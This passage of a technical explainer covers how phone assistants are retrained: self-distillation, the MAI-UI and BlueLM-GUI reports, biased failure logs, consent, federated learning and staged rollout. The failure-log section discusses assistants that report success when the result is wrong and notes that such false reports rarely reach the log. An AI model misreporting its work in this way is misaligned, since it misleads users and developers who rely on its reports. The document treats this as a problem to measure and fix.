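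The method also worked for teaching new facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, a self-distilled model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. A model with ordinary supervised training correctly answered 80%.

The main obstacle to using self-distillation in a phone assistant is size, because a small model makes poor use of a demonstration in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than ordinary supervised training at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. It also took about four times as long. Student models sometimes learned to write phrases such as "Following the example..." although they had no example in their prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss.

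Later work is less favorable. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, varying whether the teacher copy saw a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. Solutions and feedback improved the student on logic and on questions that combine several documents. On hard mathematics, eight of the nine versions made no clear difference, and the ninth lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

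Average scores on earlier skills fell by at most 3 points, but instruction following fell by as much as 8.3 points. KL divergence from the original model was only weakly related to forgetting, with a correlation of −0.19 per token and −0.48 per answer. The relationship may have been weak because there was little forgetting to predict, and because Davion and Rui computed the divergence with the trained model first, the reverse of the order that worked best in *RL's Razor*. Still, developers shouldn't rely on a small KL divergence in place of testing the old skills.

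*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a related form of self-distillation helped models learn the new task faster but didn't prevent forgetting, and could collapse on unfamiliar material. For a 3-billion-parameter assistant, the safer plan is to train it on the new skill with a separate, larger teacher, then distill from the previous release on general requests.

### What ordinary use can teach

Once an assistant is in use, developers can learn from its attempts what to train next. A failed attempt reveals a situation that the training didn't cover. A user's correction, such as "No, the other budget meeting", also supplies the right action, much like a label in DAgger. If a larger model takes over and finishes the task, the record resembles Lauffer and colleagues' training data, in which a student starts a task and a stronger model continues it.

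Each kind of record needs checking before it is used for training. A user who changes the new time from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. may be correcting a mistake or may have changed their mind. The larger model may have failed too. Approval is even less reliable, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up ratings.

### MAI-UI: passing a task to a larger model

*MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Alibaba that can hand a task to a larger model partway through. A 2-billion-parameter model operates the phone. Every few steps, it compares its progress with the user's request, looking for repeated actions, wrong inputs and other departures from the task. If it finds a problem and no sensitive data is involved, it writes a short summary of the error and passes the task to a 32-billion-parameter model in the cloud. The two models share a history of the screenshots, reasoning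 and actions so far.

The researchers trained the small model for both jobs at once. The training examples included ordinary phone tasks and records of attempts, each labeled with whether it was still on course and, if not, what had gone wrong.

On AndroidWorld, the small model alone completed 49.1% of tasks. The combined system improved on this by a relative 33.4%, to about 65.5%. The large model alone completed 73.3%, so the combined system closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two models. The combined system finished 40.5% of tasks entirely on the phone.

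Both the timing of the handover and the error summary mattered. The system did 7.7% better than one that called the large model equally often but at random moments. Removing the summary lowered the success rate by 6.9 points. On the meeting task, a useful summary might be that the assistant had opened the wrong budget meeting but hadn't yet changed anything.

A separate check on the phone can block the handover when the screen contains private information. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this on one login task, in which the small model stayed in control and eventually corrected itself. One example doesn't show how often the check would miss private information. For the meeting assistant, a strict check could block almost every handover, because calendars and messages are private.

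MAI-UI's training data came from human annotators and from agents running on simulated phones, not from users' handovers. When an attempt failed, a judge model found the first wrong action, and the researchers kept the correct steps before it. They repeatedly trained the model, had it attempt new tasks and added the good attempts to the data. A company could run the same cycle on users' handovers, but the reported gains don't measure how well that would work.

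### BlueLM-GUI: returning failures to training

The phone maker vivo describes a more complete cycle in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026). Its agent practices on hundreds of the company's own phones, which have live apps, signed-in accounts and real network delays. The training details also list simulated phones. The agent has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Storing all 35 billion at 4 bits each would take 17.5 GB, so the agent isn't a direct substitute for a 3-billion-parameter phone model.

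After each failure, the system looks for a cause in a fixed order. It first checks for outside problems, such as a crashed app or a lost connection, and then for a badly worded task or a faulty check. It attributes the failure to the agent only if it finds none of these. Without this order, a network failure during step 8 of the meeting task could become a lesson in how to send messages.

The agent's own failures become new training data in one of three ways:

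- **One wrong step.** A stronger model writes the correct action for that step, with human reviewers handling the uncertain cases.
- **A task that was too ambitious.** The system keeps the correct opening steps and rewrites the request to match them. If the assistant found a free slot but couldn't change the event, the request becomes "Find a time on Friday when everyone is free".
- **A mistake that keeps recurring.** A stronger model writes many new tasks that test the same weakness.

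In reinforcement learning, the system keeps training the agent on tasks it sometimes completes. The system removes tasks the agent always completes and sends out for repair any that the agent always fails. The removed tasks are still worth keeping as tests, because later training could undo the skills they cover.

The clearest gain came from live practice. On vivo's basic test, the agent scored 74.9% after supervised training. Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts lowered the score to 73.9%, while practice on live devices raised it to 82.0%. Recorded attempts can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A developer with a large log of failures may therefore get better results by recreating those situations for practice than by running reinforcement learning on the log.

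More consistent grading also helped. In one comparison, vivo replaced a single overall judgment with a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screen, and had the judge repeat its assessment five times. The trained agent's score rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

Over the whole process, the score on AndroidWorld rose from 71.1% for the starting model to 84.9%. On vivo's harder test, it rose from 42.2% to 87.4%, but the company designed that test partly around its own models' failures. None of the reported comparisons separates how much of the gain came from repairing failures.

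### The failures that never reach the log

Logged failures are a biased sample, because some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. Suppose an assistant fails 1,000 times:

| Kind of failure | Actual number | Chance of entering the log | Number in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| It visibly gets stuck | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| It reports success but the result is wrong | 600 | 5% | 30 |

False reports make up 60% of the failures but only 8% of the log. A developer who trains on the unmodified log will mostly teach the assistant to get unstuck.

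If the developer knew the logging rates, they could correct the proportions by counting each false report 20 times and each stall about 1.1 times. But 30 examples can't represent 600 varied mistakes well, and developers usually don't know the rates. Checking a random sample of all attempts, including apparent successes, would let them estimate the rates and find more examples of the hidden failures.

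The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* points out that successful attempts are also a biased sample, since they show little about repairing mistakes. Privacy rules create another gap in the data. If an assistant never shares screens that contain passwords, its developer will see few login failures. People who agree to share their data may also use their phones differently from those who refuse.

### Consent and the people in the calendar

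A user may be willing to let a cloud model read their calendar to finish a task, but not to let the company keep the record. A developer should therefore ask for permission to train on a request separately from permission to carry it out, as Apple does with its opt-in program for Siri requests.

The record of the meeting task may also contain the names, availability and replies of twelve invitees, although only one person agreed to share data and the others were never asked. Deleting the names may not be enough, since the date, subject and number of people can still identify a meeting.

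The developer can often keep the structure of a failure and discard its content. For example, knowing that the assistant opened the wrong one of two budget meetings on the same day is enough to build a simulated task with invented people. A script or stronger model can then supply the demonstration. This loses some realistic detail but makes later deletion easier. Removing a real record from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so developers who keep real records need to track which releases used them.

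### Training on one phone or across many

Training on the phone keeps the records there. Geyko and colleagues showed that this can work for one user's short history. It produces a personal adapter, which fits only the version of the main model it was trained with. When the company replaces that model, the phone has to train the adapter again, and the personalization is lost unless the phone has kept the old records.

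Federated learning lets many phones contribute to one shared model. A server sends the current weights or adapter to a group of phones, each phone trains on its own records, and the server averages the changes they send back. Each phone sends far less data when it trains an adapter instead of the full model.

Each LoRA adapter is a product of two matrices, so averaging the matrices separately generally gives a different result from averaging the products. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single number. Suppose training produces 1 and 1 on one phone, and −1 and −1 on another. Both products are 1, so the two adapters have the same effect. But if the server averages the first numbers and the second numbers separately, it gets 0 and 0, and the shared adapter does nothing. The server can average the products instead, but the result may no longer fit in an adapter of the same size.

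Changes in weights can also reveal information about the records used to compute them. Secure aggregation uses cryptography so that the server can read only the sum of many phones' changes. Developers can also limit the size of each phone's contribution and add random noise, which gives a measurable privacy guarantee but reduces accuracy somewhat.

Both approaches still lack a teacher, since a large model won't fit on the phone. Training on phones therefore suits preferences and corrections that users supply.

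### Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

Before releasing an update, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same tasks. If the new version completes 820 of 1,000 tasks and the old one completed 800, the update may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30 new ones. The developer should inspect those 30, because one of the new failures may be a message sent to the wrong person.

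Scores for separate skills matter as much as the average. In the tool-use experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, ordinary supervised training lowered the average score on earlier skills by 9.5 points, but lowered the instruction-following score by 24.5. Tests should use the exact version that will run on phones, including its compression and adapters, and cover the apps users currently have.

Tests before release can easily miss rare errors. If an assistant sends no wrong messages in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). An assistant with an error rate of 0.1% would make no mistakes in 300 trials 74% of the time. If 10 million users each made one request a day, that rate would mean 10,000 wrong messages daily.

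A staged rollout limits the damage by giving the update to a small group first. If 1% of those users get it, the same fault causes about 100 wrong messages a day, enough to detect if the developer measures the right thing. Choosing the group at random and comparing it with users on the old version separates the update's effects from those of a holiday or an app change. The developer should decide in advance which results will stop the rollout. These should include failed checks and tasks users had to undo, since satisfaction ratings can miss a false report of success.

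Going back to an earlier version requires the old weights and the adapters, instructions and tool definitions that worked with them. A phone can easily keep a previous adapter, but a second full model would take up about 1.5 GB, so some phones may have to download the old model again. The developer also needs to keep testing the old version against current apps, because a calendar update, for example, may have broken it.

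Restoring the old weights can't recall messages that the faulty version sent, so the assistant also needs a record of its actions that lets users find and correct them. The old weights remain useful even after a successful release, because if someone discovers a lost skill months later, the version that still had it can serve as the teacher.
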